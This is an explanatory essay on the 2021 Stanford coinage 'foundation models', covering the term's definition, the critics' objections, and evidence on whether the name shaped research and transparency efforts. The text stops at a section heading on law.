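# The dispute over the name "foundation models", and whether AI terms shape research and regulation

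## What Stanford named, and its reasons for the word

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train once on a broad range of data and then adapt to many different tasks. Most chatbots, image generators and coding assistants are built on one. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues proposed the term in August 2021 in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 200-page report from Stanford University. Models of this kind already had several other names. Other researchers adopted the new term, legislators later borrowed its definition, and a dispute began over whether the term describes these models or promotes them.

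The report grew out of an engineering exercise. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a text-generating model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, recalled in Stanford's *Podcast episode* (2022) of 13 June that GPT-3 had astonished him, and that he had asked a colleague, Chris Ré, why Stanford should not train its own model. Rishi Bommasani, a doctoral student who became the report's lead author, said in Stanford's *Podcast episode* (2022) of 11 April that the group planned to reproduce the older and much smaller GPT-2 first, as a warm-up, and that this took six or seven months. Some training runs collapsed at 355 million parameters, about a five-hundredth of GPT-3's size. Published papers hardly mentioned the problem, though other teams that trained such models turned out to have their own unpublished tricks for preventing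 it.

Meanwhile Liang had been finding lawyers, doctors, economists and philosophers across the university who were interested in the same few models. He asked each area for a one-page note. Every note ran longer, and together they became a report of 26 sections by more than a hundred authors. It came out alongside a new institution, the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021) presented on 18 August as an initiative of more than 175 researchers. A public workshop followed on 23 and 24 August. The programme from Stanford CRFM (2021) lists speakers from Google, Facebook, OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics, and a closing session on harms. According to Tech Brew's *At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021), some of the experts criticised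 the framing.

### The models and the definition

Developers make these models in two steps. The first is pretraining, a long and expensive run over a huge collection of text, images or other data, with no particular application in view. It usually relies on self-supervision, in which the training tasks are generated automatically from the data, so nobody has to label it. The report's example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In training, BERT receives a sentence with a word missing, such as "I like ___ sprouts", and predicts the missing word from the words around it. The original sentence supplies the answer, so any text can serve as training material. GPT-3 was trained on a similar task, predicting what comes next. Given "The sandwich contains peanut", a good model continues with "butter".

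The second step is adaptation. A developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the task, or leave it as it is and describe the task in a prompt. A real product often needs more, such as rules about what the system may output, a filter for abusive language, or a check of its answers against trusted documents.

Bommasani and colleagues define a foundation model as "any model that is trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" and that developers can adapt, for instance by fine-tuning, to "a wide range of downstream tasks". Downstream tasks are later uses of the model, such as summarising contracts or sorting complaints. Their examples are BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on images paired with text.

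The definition does not specify how broad the data must be or how wide the range of tasks, and the word "generally" allows for models trained without self-supervision. The report's own chapters differ on this point. In the philosophy chapter, Christopher Potts and five co-authors concede that no precise technical definition exists and call the term "an informal label for a large family of models", but they treat self-supervision as arguably the one feature that every member shares. A footnote in the law chapter also requires it. The workshop invitation does not mention self-supervision and uses "raw data" where the report uses "broad data". Such differences do little harm in a research label, and Potts and his co-authors expected the family to change as research went on. The lack of a precise definition is more awkward for anyone who has to decide whether a given model qualifies.

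### Emergence and homogenization

Bommasani and colleagues use two words to sum up why these models matter. The first is emergence, which means that behaviour arises in training without anyone having designed it. They see foundation models as the latest stage in a long trend towards emergence. In early machine learning, a system learned to do a task from examples, but people still chose which features of the data it should look at. With deep learning, which uses neural networks of many layers, the system learned the features from the data too. With foundation models, whole abilities also emerge from training. Their main example is in-context learning, in which GPT-3 takes up a new task from a description or a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. OpenAI had neither trained GPT-3 specifically for this nor expected it.

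Liang was persuaded by what a system could do after learning only to predict the next piece of text. On the June podcast from Stanford, he listed answering questions, summarising, translating and reformatting dates. BERT had raised scores on a wide range of tests, which impressed him, but he said, "I would not have started a center based on BERT". Yet BERT is the first example in the report, so the term covers much more than the development that led Stanford's researchers to look for a name.

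BERT belongs there because of the second word, homogenization, which means that the same few models underlie a great many applications. By 2021 much of the research on language processing rested on BERT, which the report calls "a particular (and somewhat arbitrary) foundation model". Bommasani and Liang, in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, a post of October 2021, describe the consequences as a double-edged sword. Making the shared model more robust or less biased can benefit everything built on it, but a security hole or prejudice in the model can spread to everything too. The worry behind the two words is that a large part of the field was coming to depend on a handful of models whose behaviour nobody had designed or fully understood.

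### The search for a word

The models did not necessarily need a new name. Bommasani and colleagues admit that the models were not technically new, since deep neural networks and self-supervised learning had existed for decades. But their scale had changed, and with it the range of uses.

The Stanford group thought each existing term had a defect. "Language model" was too narrow, because similar models already existed for images, computer code, speech, proteins and molecules. "Self-supervised model" described only the training objective. "Pretrained model", Bommasani and Liang wrote, suggested that everything noteworthy happened after pretraining. The report also considers "general-purpose model" and "multi-purpose model", which convey that one model can serve many tasks but not that it is unfinished and needs adapting first. "Task-agnostic model" describes how developers train these systems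 but not the consequences for applications.

Only the complaint about "language model" is that the term covers the wrong set of things. "Pretrained model" and "self-supervised model" cover almost exactly the models Stanford had in mind. The objection to them is about emphasis, which depends on what you want people to notice.

The group then considered new terms, which Bommasani and Liang say included base model, broadbase model, inframodel, platform model, polymodel, pluripotent model, generalist model and universal model. The debate took several weeks and included a tournament in which everyone in the centre had a say. "Foundation model" won, though Bommasani and Liang admit that it was not everyone's favourite, even within the centre.

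Bommasani and Liang give two reasons for choosing "foundation". The first is that a foundation is built first and is useless until someone builds the rest. Liang later made the same point in an interview with the software company Snorkel AI, saying that you cannot move into a house that consists only of its foundation. The second is that people who rely on a foundation need it to be sound, so the word was meant to remind developers to build carefully and everyone else to inspect the work. It was not meant to certify that the work was good, and Bommasani and Liang judged the existing models to be "shaky foundations in significant ways".

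That phrase is also their argument for "foundation" over "foundational". "Foundational" implies that something supplies fundamental principles, and they did not want to say that about BERT. They point out that one can speak of shaky foundations, whereas "shaky and foundational" is hardly English. They wanted "foundation" to describe what a model does for the applications built on it, and they denied that such models were by themselves the foundation of AI. The semantic distinction is fair, but it was optimistic to expect people to hear the word that way, and they acknowledged that many found "foundational model" more natural. On the day of the launch, Axios' *AI's shaky foundations* (2021) described a report on "foundational AI systems".

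Every large language model (LLM) is a foundation model under this scheme, but some foundation models, such as CLIP, are not LLMs. Bommasani and Liang proposed keeping the older terms for narrower uses. They would use "large language model" to emphasise language and scale, "pretrained model" to emphasise adaptation, "self-supervised model" to refer to the training objective, and "foundation model" for the whole class and its function. They acknowledged that the best-known foundation models in 2021 were LLMs, so their case for a broader term was partly a forecast. On the April podcast from Stanford, Bommasani compared the expected spread beyond language to the history of deep learning, which many people first associated with computer vision before it spread across all of AI.

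### A role and a claim of importance

The name has two functions, and it can serve one without serving the other. One is to describe the model's role. Bommasani and colleagues call foundation models "intermediary assets" that people should not generally use directly, and they place training within a chain of five stages: data creation, data curation, training, adaptation and deployment. A model that can produce abusive text might be tolerable if people downstream take suitable precautions, so a question such as whether a model is ethical needs a separate answer for each stage. Someone who thinks of the model as the finished system will look for harms and remedies only in the model itself.

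The name's other function is to tell people that the models matter. The report's section on naming says that the older technical terms fail to convey the significance of the change to anyone outside machine learning, and it describes the class as distinctive in its "sociological impact". Bommasani went a little further in April 2022. After giving the technical definition, he told Stanford's podcast that a shift in how people think about AI, or in how they do the work, might characterise these models equally well or better. If he is right, a model belongs to the class partly because of what people do with it, so a name that encourages people to build on such models would help to enlarge the class.

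Liang's later explanations also emphasise the models' importance. In the June 2022 podcast he described how the centre began but not how it chose the word. About two years after the launch, he told Snorkel AI that "language model" had "undersold the potential of these models". In an interview for Stanford Engineering's *The future of AI Chat* he said that the older term neither covered images and proteins nor conveyed how important the models would be. He added that the shift from many separate models to one central model deserved its own name. None of this contradicts what he and Bommasani wrote in 2021, but the emphasis has shifted from the care the models called for, which they complained in October 2021 that most existing terms did not convey, to the models' value.

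At the launch, the technology's importance was used both to warn about it and to promote it. Axios reported that the group was sounding an alarm about powerful and poorly understood systems. The same day, Stanford HAI published an announcement promising "a new type of technology" that would power the AI systems of the future. That promise is hard to reconcile with the report's own statement that the technology was not new.

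The term's claim of importance may also have lasted better than its description of a role. The introduction to Liang's interview with Stanford Engineering explains foundation models as "general-purpose models trained at immense scale, such as ChatGPT". But ChatGPT is a product that OpenAI had already adapted for conversation, and the report had rejected "general-purpose" because it hides the need for adaptation. One blurb is weak evidence of usage, though this one came from Liang's own university.

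Bommasani and Liang wrote that they hoped others would adopt the term, but they also asked readers to look past the name to the substance. On the April podcast from Stanford, Bommasani passed on a remark by his adviser, the linguist Dan Jurafsky, that scientists seldom write a paper describing a paradigm, and that when they do, they write it at the paradigm's end. The Stanford group had tried to describe one near its beginning, partly, Bommasani said, because they wanted to change how it developed.

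## The objections to the name, and Stanford's answers

The objections began at Stanford's workshop, five days after the launch. Few critics thought the models were useless, and one of the sharpest had helped pioneer the method.

### Overclaiming

Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, sat on a panel at the workshop and called the models "castles in the air". Tech Monitor's *Foundation models may be future of AI* quotes him as saying there was a "fakeness" about the models' language and no real understanding. His written version, *Response on "Foundation Models"*, is friendlier. He likes the idea of training one big general model and then fine-tuning it. His own group did this in 2014, pretraining a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuning it to detect objects.

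The name bothered him because it seemed to present these models as the next basis for AI research in general. Over sixty years, researchers had advocated logic, rule-based expert systems, probabilistic models and deep learning for that role. He allowed that this claim was "perhaps stronger" than the report's writers intended.

Malik's argument against the strong claim rests on the embodiment hypothesis from cognitive science, which holds that intelligence develops as an agent senses its surroundings and acts on them. He counts perception, action, common-sense physics, theories of other people's minds, and language learned in contact with the world as important components of AI. He doubts that research can reach broad intelligence while neglecting many of them, though he does not think AI has to develop as a baby does. He compared LLMs to floating castles, though "quite useful" ones, because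 they learned from text and so lacked grounding, meaning a link between their words and perception or action.

Bommasani and Liang quoted Malik's list of components and agreed that grounding matters, but replied that foundation models can have it. Besides CLIP, they named MERLOT, which learns from YouTube videos with transcribed speech, and PIGLeT, which joins a language model to a second network that models how physical objects behave. Their denial that such models are by themselves the foundation of AI fully answers the strong claim. Their examples are less convincing. CLIP and MERLOT take in pictures and video but never act, and the embodiment hypothesis requires both perception and action. PIGLeT's knowledge of physics comes from the second network, so it shows only that a language model can get grounding from another system, which Malik had not denied.

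Developers have since added action to the training data. NeuroAI Lab's *Robot Capabilities as Probabilistic Inference over Next Token Prediction* describes PsiBorg, which the lab calls a foundation model. PsiBorg builds on a model of internet video and adds training on videos of robots and on records that pair what a robot observed with what it did. It predicts the robot's next actions much as GPT-3 predicts the next word. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects all of robot learning to develop as LLMs did. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, reported progress in August towards robots that infer a task from a demonstration, roughly as GPT-3 infers one from a prompt. Robots are still far behind chatbots, and they struggle to untangle cables or chop vegetables, according to The Information's *Robots Are in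 Their GPT-2 Era*. Stanford's answer on grounding looks better than it did in 2021, but that is because researchers added the kind of experience that Malik had found missing.

*Has AI found a new Foundation?*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, focuses more on reliability. Marcus and Davis point out that a word processor is possible because the operating system underneath stores and retrieves files with almost perfect reliability. GPT-3 was nowhere near that reliable. When they gave it a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, it continued with the person drinking the mixture and dying. In tests by the linguist Allyson Ettinger, BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird". Another group tried GPT-3 as a medical adviser, and it encouraged suicide when a test user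 asked about it.

Marcus and Davis then list seven requirements for a foundation for AI. It should keep track of the state of the world, hold reusable real-world knowledge, reason about how things relate, and work out the meaning of a whole from its parts. It should also have common sense about time, space and causes, draw inferences from what it knows, and reason about human values.

This list is a weaker objection to the name than the point about reliability. The critics' own example of a proper foundation, an operating system, has no common sense and no grasp of human values. The seven items describe a general intelligence, which is more than the Stanford group claimed to have.

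Stanford answers the objection about reliability by saying that "foundation" describes a function and that foundations can be shaky. The word described the function accurately. Google's search engine already used BERT in 2021, so Davis went too far when he told Tech Monitor that such models were "not foundational for AI, or anything else". But Bommasani and colleagues also chose the word to suggest stability, safety and security, and in the same passage they admitted that they could not tell whether the foundation was trustworthy. Marcus and Davis asked why anyone would then choose so grand a name. Liang came close to answering when he told Tech Monitor that the idea of a model as the bedrock of AI systems was "aspirational". That is honest, but people new to the name cannot tell which of its associations are aspirations. Stanford's answer deals with Malik's objection better than with this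 one.

Bommasani and Liang's post does not address a question from Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for work on probability and causal reasoning. Marcus and Davis quote a tweet in which Pearl asked what scientific principle would let foundation models get around the theoretical limits of methods that rely on data. One such limit, a theme of Pearl's work, is that correlation alone does not establish causation.

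### The complaints of 2021 and the models of 2026

Some of the critics' evidence is out of date. Marcus and Davis wrote that foundation models were "lousy at arithmetic" and had "no natural way to interface with databases", and gave the example of converting 1,256 Indian rupees to Danish kroner. A chatbot in late 2026 can look up the exchange rate and do the multiplication, or write a short program to do it. Current models also handle the word "not" in simple sentences about robins, and correctly answer that cranberry and grape juice are safe to mix. Marcus and Davis thought that foundation models had made only a modest difference to practical AI outside a few language applications, such as translation and web search. Malik remarked that LLMs had shown their power only in "narrow" settings. Neither claim is still true, since a single model now writes software, drafts contracts and tutors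 schoolchildren.

Marcus and Davis's claim about games is harder to judge. They saw no reason to think that foundation models could, on their own, match AlphaGo, which searches through possible Go moves, or the poker program Libratus. A current model can write and run a search program, but playing with that program's help hardly counts as playing on its own.

The same qualification applies to databases and, in part, to arithmetic. Better training accounts for much of the improvement, but developers also connected the models to search engines, calculators and tools for running code. Stanford can cite these additions in its favour, because it said from the start that the model was unfinished, and so can Marcus and Davis, who had doubted that large pretrained models would be enough on their own.

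A capable model can also be unreliable. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Fragile foundations* (2025) describes a chatbot at Austria's employment agency that steered women towards cooking or nursing and men towards IT. It also describes parents in California who reported that a chatbot had reinforced their son's suicidal thoughts, a case similar to the medical example of 2021. Single cases like these don't establish a failure rate. But anyone who builds on a model needs to know how often and when it fails, and they can't learn that from improvements in its arithmetic.

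A name can be premature when people coin it and fit five years later, so stronger models are better evidence for Stanford's forecast than for its choice of word. Performance also doesn't settle how much the models understand. In 2021 Liang mostly agreed with the critics that the models had no real understanding, and he told Tech Monitor that people would take "longer and longer" to find this out. You would expect impressive models in 2026 whether he was right or the models had come to understand a good deal.

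### Lost history

Meredith Whittaker, faculty director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, objected to what the new name would hide. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had left the company in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of LLMs. According to the London Review of Books' *Stochastic Parrots*, managers suggested changes and Gebru resisted them. Google says she resigned, and she says Google sacked her.

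The linguist Emily Bender, one of her co-authors, explained two of the paper's points to the University of Washington. Scraping the whole internet does not capture everyone's views, because many people are not online and some who are do not feel comfortable taking part. Readers can also mistake a model's output for something a person wrote and meant.

Whittaker told Tech Brew, "They renamed something that already had a name." She said that anyone who googled "foundation model" would miss the history of Gebru's dismissal, and that the "rebrand" would disconnect LLMs from earlier criticism. She called this an attempt at erasure. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech whose tweet Marcus and Davis quote, called the name a brilliant "PR stunt" because it presupposed that the models were inevitable in any future for AI.

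Stanford is right that "foundation models" covers more than LLMs and is not just a new name for them. Tech Brew had to correct an article that had implied otherwise. On the wider charge, Bommasani and Liang accepted that the term could lessen or even erase the history and criticism of LLMs. Because "LLM" would be the wrong word for many foundation models, they proposed keeping that history and criticism in mind when discussing them. They also argued that the new name gives the criticism more weight, because "foundation", unlike "large language model", makes explicit how much depends on the model.

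Some critics did use the word in this way. Margaret Mitchell had led the Google team with Gebru, and Google dismissed her too. Her keynote at the workshop is listed in Stanford CRFM's programme as "Cementing a Foundation of Inequity in AI". The Bertelsmann Stiftung made the same play on the word in 2025. The Stanford report cites the paper by Bender, Gebru and their co-authors in its first paragraph, so the charge of deliberate erasure looks unfair.

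Still, a metaphor can help people criticise the models and also draw attention away from a particular episode. Whittaker was talking about how a company had treated Gebru, a researcher who criticised its technology, and Bommasani and Liang's post does not mention her. The post also does not address Whittaker's point about search engines, a factual prediction that someone could have tested by typing both terms into Google. Neither Whittaker nor Stanford offered such a test.

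Bommasani and Liang wrote that the current trajectory "is not inevitable". The changes they had in mind were better treatment of the people whose data the models use, wider access, and less power for large technology companies. On Twitter, Bender had asked a blunter question about the workshop: "Is 'Don't' a possible answer here?" The Stanford report leaves some room for that answer, because it treats deploying a model as a separate decision from building it, but it also describes widespread deployment as "impending". Riedl's objection still stands, though it applies more to the report's general outlook than to the name.

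### Money and attention

Bender also complained that LLMs and their "associated overpromises" were crowding out all other research. Marcus and Davis agreed, and blamed the size of Stanford's commitment. They wrote that it would not matter if "some random person" liked foundation models, but by their count 32 faculty members and 117 other researchers and students had backed the idea, and the rest of the field would follow their lead. They also complained that the report hardly mentioned other kinds of machine learning. By their reading, it mentioned nearest neighbours, a widely used method, only once in passing, and never mentioned clustering or support vector machines.

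Malik argued for variety more generally, saying that any long-term research strategy has to divide its effort between exploiting what already works and exploring what might work better. After more than forty years in AI, he thought the field regularly put too much into the current approach and noticed the next big idea late. He wrote that it made sense for Google, Facebook and Microsoft to invest in LLMs, but that universities should "let a thousand flowers bloom". He wondered where the field would find the next AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning prominent in computer vision in 2012. On this view, it was awkward for a university to organise so many people around a method that industry was already paying for.

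In *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education*, Blodgett and Madaio (2021) applied this worry to education. They argue that spending money and time on foundation models diverts attention from other educational technology and from the question of whether to build such technology at all. They compare the promises in the report's education chapter with those made for free online university courses. Supporters had said the courses would reach people who could not afford a university, but most people who completed them were already well educated and lived in rich countries. The courses also spread teaching by video lecture, which research on learning suggests is less effective than active study.

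A shared model could spread one style of teaching in the same way. The education chapter suggests training a feedback system on comments from Stack Overflow, a programming forum whose culture often drives away beginners and women. Communities argue in public about what schools should teach, but if a few companies choose the data and training tasks, teachers can only adapt the result. Much of this criticism, unlike Marcus and Davis's, would hold even if the models worked exactly as described.

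Bommasani and Liang answered that drawing attention to foundation models "need not displace or deprioritize" other research. Members of the centre also worked on unrelated and even contradictory approaches, and many had doubts about the models. Bommasani and Liang came closest to answering Pearl when they suggested combining foundation models with other methods. Causal networks and probabilistic programs impose a strong structure on a problem, but finding an answer with them can take a lot of computation. A foundation model could quickly propose likely answers for such a method to work from. They compared this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, with the foundation model supplying the fast part.

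The reply does not answer the objection. The critics were concerned that grants, jobs and journal space are limited, so more for one approach may mean less for another. Nobody had said that the two kinds of research were incompatible in principle. The proposed combinations would also use causal methods alongside foundation models, while Malik was asking for work that might replace those models. Davis told Tech Monitor in late 2021 that "you can hardly get a paper published these days" unless it used an LLM. If that was true only months after the launch, the trend was probably older than the name. Evidence from later years is needed to determine whether the name then strengthened the trend.

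The two sides disagreed less about education than they seemed to. Bommasani and Liang agreed that a small group of rich organisations controlled development and that this development generally failed to put people at the centre, and they wanted wider access. Whittaker had already replied on Twitter that wider access to computing could also increase the power of the few companies that controlled it. Blodgett and Madaio wanted technology, where schools needed it at all, to answer to local needs from the start.

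### Other names

Among the critics, the AI researcher Deb Raji suggested "large base models" instead, and Mitchell preferred to think of the models as "support structures". Both phrases keep the idea that other things rest on the model but drop the implication that it is solid ground. This suggests that the critics' main objection was not to Stanford's description of the models' function. Raji's proposal is very close to "base model", which the Stanford group had considered and rejected. It would have conveyed most of what Bommasani and Liang say they meant by "foundation", with less room for misunderstanding.

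A later proposal, *Foundation models are platform models* (2024), draws attention to ownership. Burkhardt and Rieder start from prompting, which lets people with different needs program a model by describing what they want. This makes the model a platform on which others run their own tasks. Burkhardt and Rieder connect this with changes in costs, with centralization and with lock-in, where users find it hard to leave, and conclude that it strengthens the hold of the largest technology companies over computing and many other industries.

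"Platform model" was also on Stanford's list of candidates. That name would have led people to ask who runs the model and on what terms, whereas "foundation" leads them to ask whether it is sound. "Platform" fits a model that a company hosts and charges for better than one that anybody can download. Burkhardt and Rieder do not use "platform model" as a substitute. They put "foundation models" in their title, as did Blodgett and Madaio, who called that name "contested".

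## Did the name change what researchers work on?

The name's effect is the difference between what researchers did and what they would have done if the Stanford group had chosen "large base models" in 2021 and every company had released the same systems on the same dates. Nobody can run that experiment, but the name could have affected research in three ways. It could have changed what people believed the models could do. It could have changed which projects won money and places at conferences, as the critics feared when they predicted that other research would starve. It could also have changed which systems researchers studied together and compared with one another.

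### What people believe about a system

The worry that names mislead AI researchers is much older than foundation models. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised "wishful mnemonics", the habit of naming part of a program after an ability the programmer hopes it has. Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* gives UNDERSTAND and GOAL as examples. Once a programmer has called a procedure UNDERSTAND, people can easily mistake whatever it does for understanding, and the programmer may be the first to do so. McDermott proposed calling the procedure something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood.

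"Foundation" is a milder case because it does not name a mental ability. Only its suggestion of soundness, which Liang called aspirational, is wishful in McDermott's sense.

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a name can change how people judge a system. In the first online experiment, 397 native English speakers, most of them in Britain, each saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" or "computer program", with no description of the system. Participants rated "artificial intelligence" as more complex than "automated system" and more competent than "algorithm" or "machine learning". The choice of term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 18% in how competent it seemed and 11% in how complex it seemed.

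In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story in which a system either assigned maintenance work to a factory worker or evaluated a customer service worker's calls. The researchers changed only the term for the system, or replaced the system with a human manager. On the whole, people thought an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" was fairer than "artificial intelligence" and trusted it more. A longer questionnaire about the justice of the procedure showed no such effect. Ratings also depended on the task, with "sophisticated statistical model" rated best of any term for evaluating calls and worst for assigning maintenance.

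The stories came from an earlier experiment by Lee, who used the word "algorithm" and found no significant difference between people's trust in the algorithm and in a human manager when the task was assigning work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but with the other four terms people trusted the manager more. They concluded that the choice of word can determine whether a finding replicates. They may be right, but wording can't be the whole explanation, because one of those four terms was "algorithm", the word Lee had used.

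The experiments did not test "foundation model", and the participants had far less information about the systems than a researcher has. Someone who works with BERT can look up its test scores and try it out. The first experiment also asked the more concrete question of whether the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Here even the lay participants' answers did not differ significantly between "artificial intelligence" and any other term. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison made people treat every term as "not a human". The experiments are probably a better guide to how a hospital manager or a grant panel from another field would react to "foundation model" than to how a machine learning researcher would.

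### Papers, money and computing power

A count of papers that contain the phrase "foundation model" would be weak evidence of whether the name changed what researchers work on, because a team that used the phrase in 2023 might have described the same work as pretraining in 2020. Mentions are also a poor guide to whether researchers use the models. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined half a million scientific papers that cite foundation models and found that counting citations overestimated real use by 160%.

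Counts are more informative when they include other names for the models. For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), Hao, Huang and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 34,828 papers accepted at eight conferences for "foundation model", "language model" and similar phrases. The share of papers that matched rose from 2% in 2022 to 10% in 2023 and 35% in 2024.

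By then BERT (2018), GPT-3 (2020), Stanford's name (August 2021) and ChatGPT (November 2022) had all appeared, but the rise followed ChatGPT most closely. The pattern is clearest at ACL and EMNLP, two large conferences on language processing. Papers for ACL 2022 were due about three months after Stanford's launch, and 5.8% of those accepted matched. The share was 5.9% at EMNLP 2022, which had a deadline the following June. It rose to 12.7% at ACL 2023, which had a deadline within weeks of ChatGPT's release, then to 29.4% at EMNLP 2023, which had another June deadline, and to over half at both conferences in 2024.

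The figures for 2022 are almost certainly too low. Hao and colleagues found no matching papers that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, although its programme included LoRA, a well-known method for fine-tuning large language models. The true rise was therefore less steep, but a second count shows a sharp increase starting at the same time. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five conferences. "Language model" appeared among the keywords of fewer than 340 papers a year up to 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. The conferences also grew, but the share of papers with this keyword still rose from under 4% in 2022 to about 19% in 2025.

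In the same count, diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, went from about 128 papers in 2022 to about 2,101 in 2025. Their name is purely technical, so a subject can attract many researchers without a grand metaphor for a name. The comparison with foundation models is imperfect, because some diffusion models are also foundation models by Stanford's definition.

Research can also change without a new name. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024) compares "language models" to the ship of Theseus, which kept its name while all its planks were replaced. Researchers likewise kept the term while replacing the models it referred to. If the name "foundation models" had redirected research as strongly as ChatGPT seems to have done, a change should be visible in the counts for 2022. These counts could easily miss a smaller or slower effect.

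Whittaker, who had accused Stanford of erasing history, also explains the trend in a way that gives the name little role. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) argues that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. A few large companies control these resources, she says, and this gives them influence over the direction of research. She compares their influence with the military's in the past and says that it puts critical researchers in a "treacherous position".

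Hao and colleagues' figures support part of this. Academic groups led 4,851 of the papers and industry groups led 1,425. Among the minority of papers that reported their funding, about 85% had government money and 29% had company money. But only 13% of the papers were mainly about pretraining. Most were about adapting or using models. The typical project used four graphics chips, and researchers used Meta's Llama models most often. So academics choose their own questions and work with public money, but they depend on models that companies have built, and would do so whatever the models were called.

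Whittaker's explanation is weaker on timing, since the companies already had the data and computers in 2021. The release of ChatGPT fits better, as does Meta's release of the first Llama models to researchers in February 2023, which let university groups run a strong language model themselves. A good name might still help a university raise money for a new centre, but these figures don't measure that.

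### Fields where the label came before the results

Researchers who took up language models after 2022 had impressive results to follow, so the name was more likely to make a difference in fields where the models had not yet produced such results. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) compares foundation models with ordinary supervised learning in three such fields: genomics, satellite images and time series (sequences of measurements, such as hourly electricity use). In ordinary supervised learning, a model learns one task from labelled or recorded examples of that task, without pretraining.

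For genomics and satellite images, Xu and colleagues started from standard convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the data. A program then chose the size and spacing of each layer's filters, tuned the training settings and kept the network that did best on data held back for checking. For time series, they used autoregression, a century-old method that predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier values. They let it look back as many as 512 steps, compared with about five in standard software.

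| Field | Average measured | Best foundation model | Tuned supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics (18 tasks) | Score, higher is better | 0.725 | 0.761 |
| Satellite images (9 tasks) | Score, higher is better | 78.80 | 77.85 |
| Time series (28 tasks) | Error, lower is better | 0.538 | 0.551 |

In genomics, the supervised networks did best, although they had at most 10.5 million parameters and some of the pretrained models had 2.5 billion. In satellite imaging, three of the eleven pretrained models did better on average than the supervised networks. The paper's introduction overstates the time-series result in saying that autoregression matches or beats every open foundation model. A small model called TTM did slightly better on three of the paper's four summary measures, though its average error was only about 2% lower and the autoregression had no more than 513 parameters.

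Supporters of foundation models often say that pretraining helps most when data for the task is scarce. When Xu and colleagues cut the training data for each task to a fifth, two foundation models beat the supervised method in genomics, and one beat it in each of the other fields. The comparison covered only classification and forecasting, using models available by late 2024. It did not test exploratory work, which biologists also use genomic models for.

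Many teams missed such simple competitors because they compared a new foundation model only with other foundation models. Xu and colleagues found this pattern in many papers and call it an "echo chamber". The habit made sense in language processing, where BERT had beaten the older methods by a wide margin. Researchers in the specialised fields adopted it even though their own models had no such lead.

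A label that puts a genome model in the same class as GPT-3 could encourage researchers to skip comparisons with simpler models, since it suggests that the general approach has already been shown to work. But BERT's reputation was enough to start the trend. DNABERT, which applies BERT's method to DNA and borrows its name, came out months before Stanford launched the term. A fairer test of the label would compare papers on similar models, some presented as "foundation models" and others only as "pretrained", to see whether the first group leaves out simpler competitors more often. Xu and colleagues did not make that comparison, so their results show that researchers were more enthusiastic than the evidence justified, but not that the name was the cause.

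### Which systems researchers study together

The term's influence is clearest in how researchers now define their subject. Trišović and colleagues count AlexNet as a foundation model, though Malik had wondered where the field would find the next AlexNet if everyone worked on foundation models. They also count other vision models that, like AlexNet, learned from labelled photographs years before anyone used the term. Their definition requires costly pretraining and wide reuse but does not mention self-supervision. By this definition, the share of scientific publications that used or adapted a foundation model grew from 0.06% in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024, and vision models account for 62% of the use.

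CRFM's own Foundation Model Transparency Index applies the category to companies. It aims to get developers to share more about how they build and deploy their models, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). Researchers score each company on 100 indicators covering the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. One indicator in the latest edition is whether the company discloses how much computation the final training run took.

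The index is some evidence against Whittaker's charge that the new name would obscure earlier criticism, since its original indicators on data drew partly on 2018 work by Bender and by Gebru. It also scores Midjourney, an image company that an index of large language models would have left out. But an index of "large base models" could have used the same indicators and covered the same companies. A category broader than language made the index possible, and the metaphor of a foundation added little.

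It is less clear whether this scrutiny changed the companies. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the index, together with other interventions, drives improvements. Part of the rise came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already published, while in 2024 they asked companies for reports, which could include new information. That information is a gain, even if it makes the scores harder to compare.

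The average score then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that this was the first edition to change the indicators. The list of companies had changed too, so the average is not directly comparable with the previous one. But some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computation and energy it used in training, but in 2025 it did not. Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive about training data, training computation, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. The first edition had found the same gaps two years earlier, except the one about how people use the models.

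## Did the name change the law?

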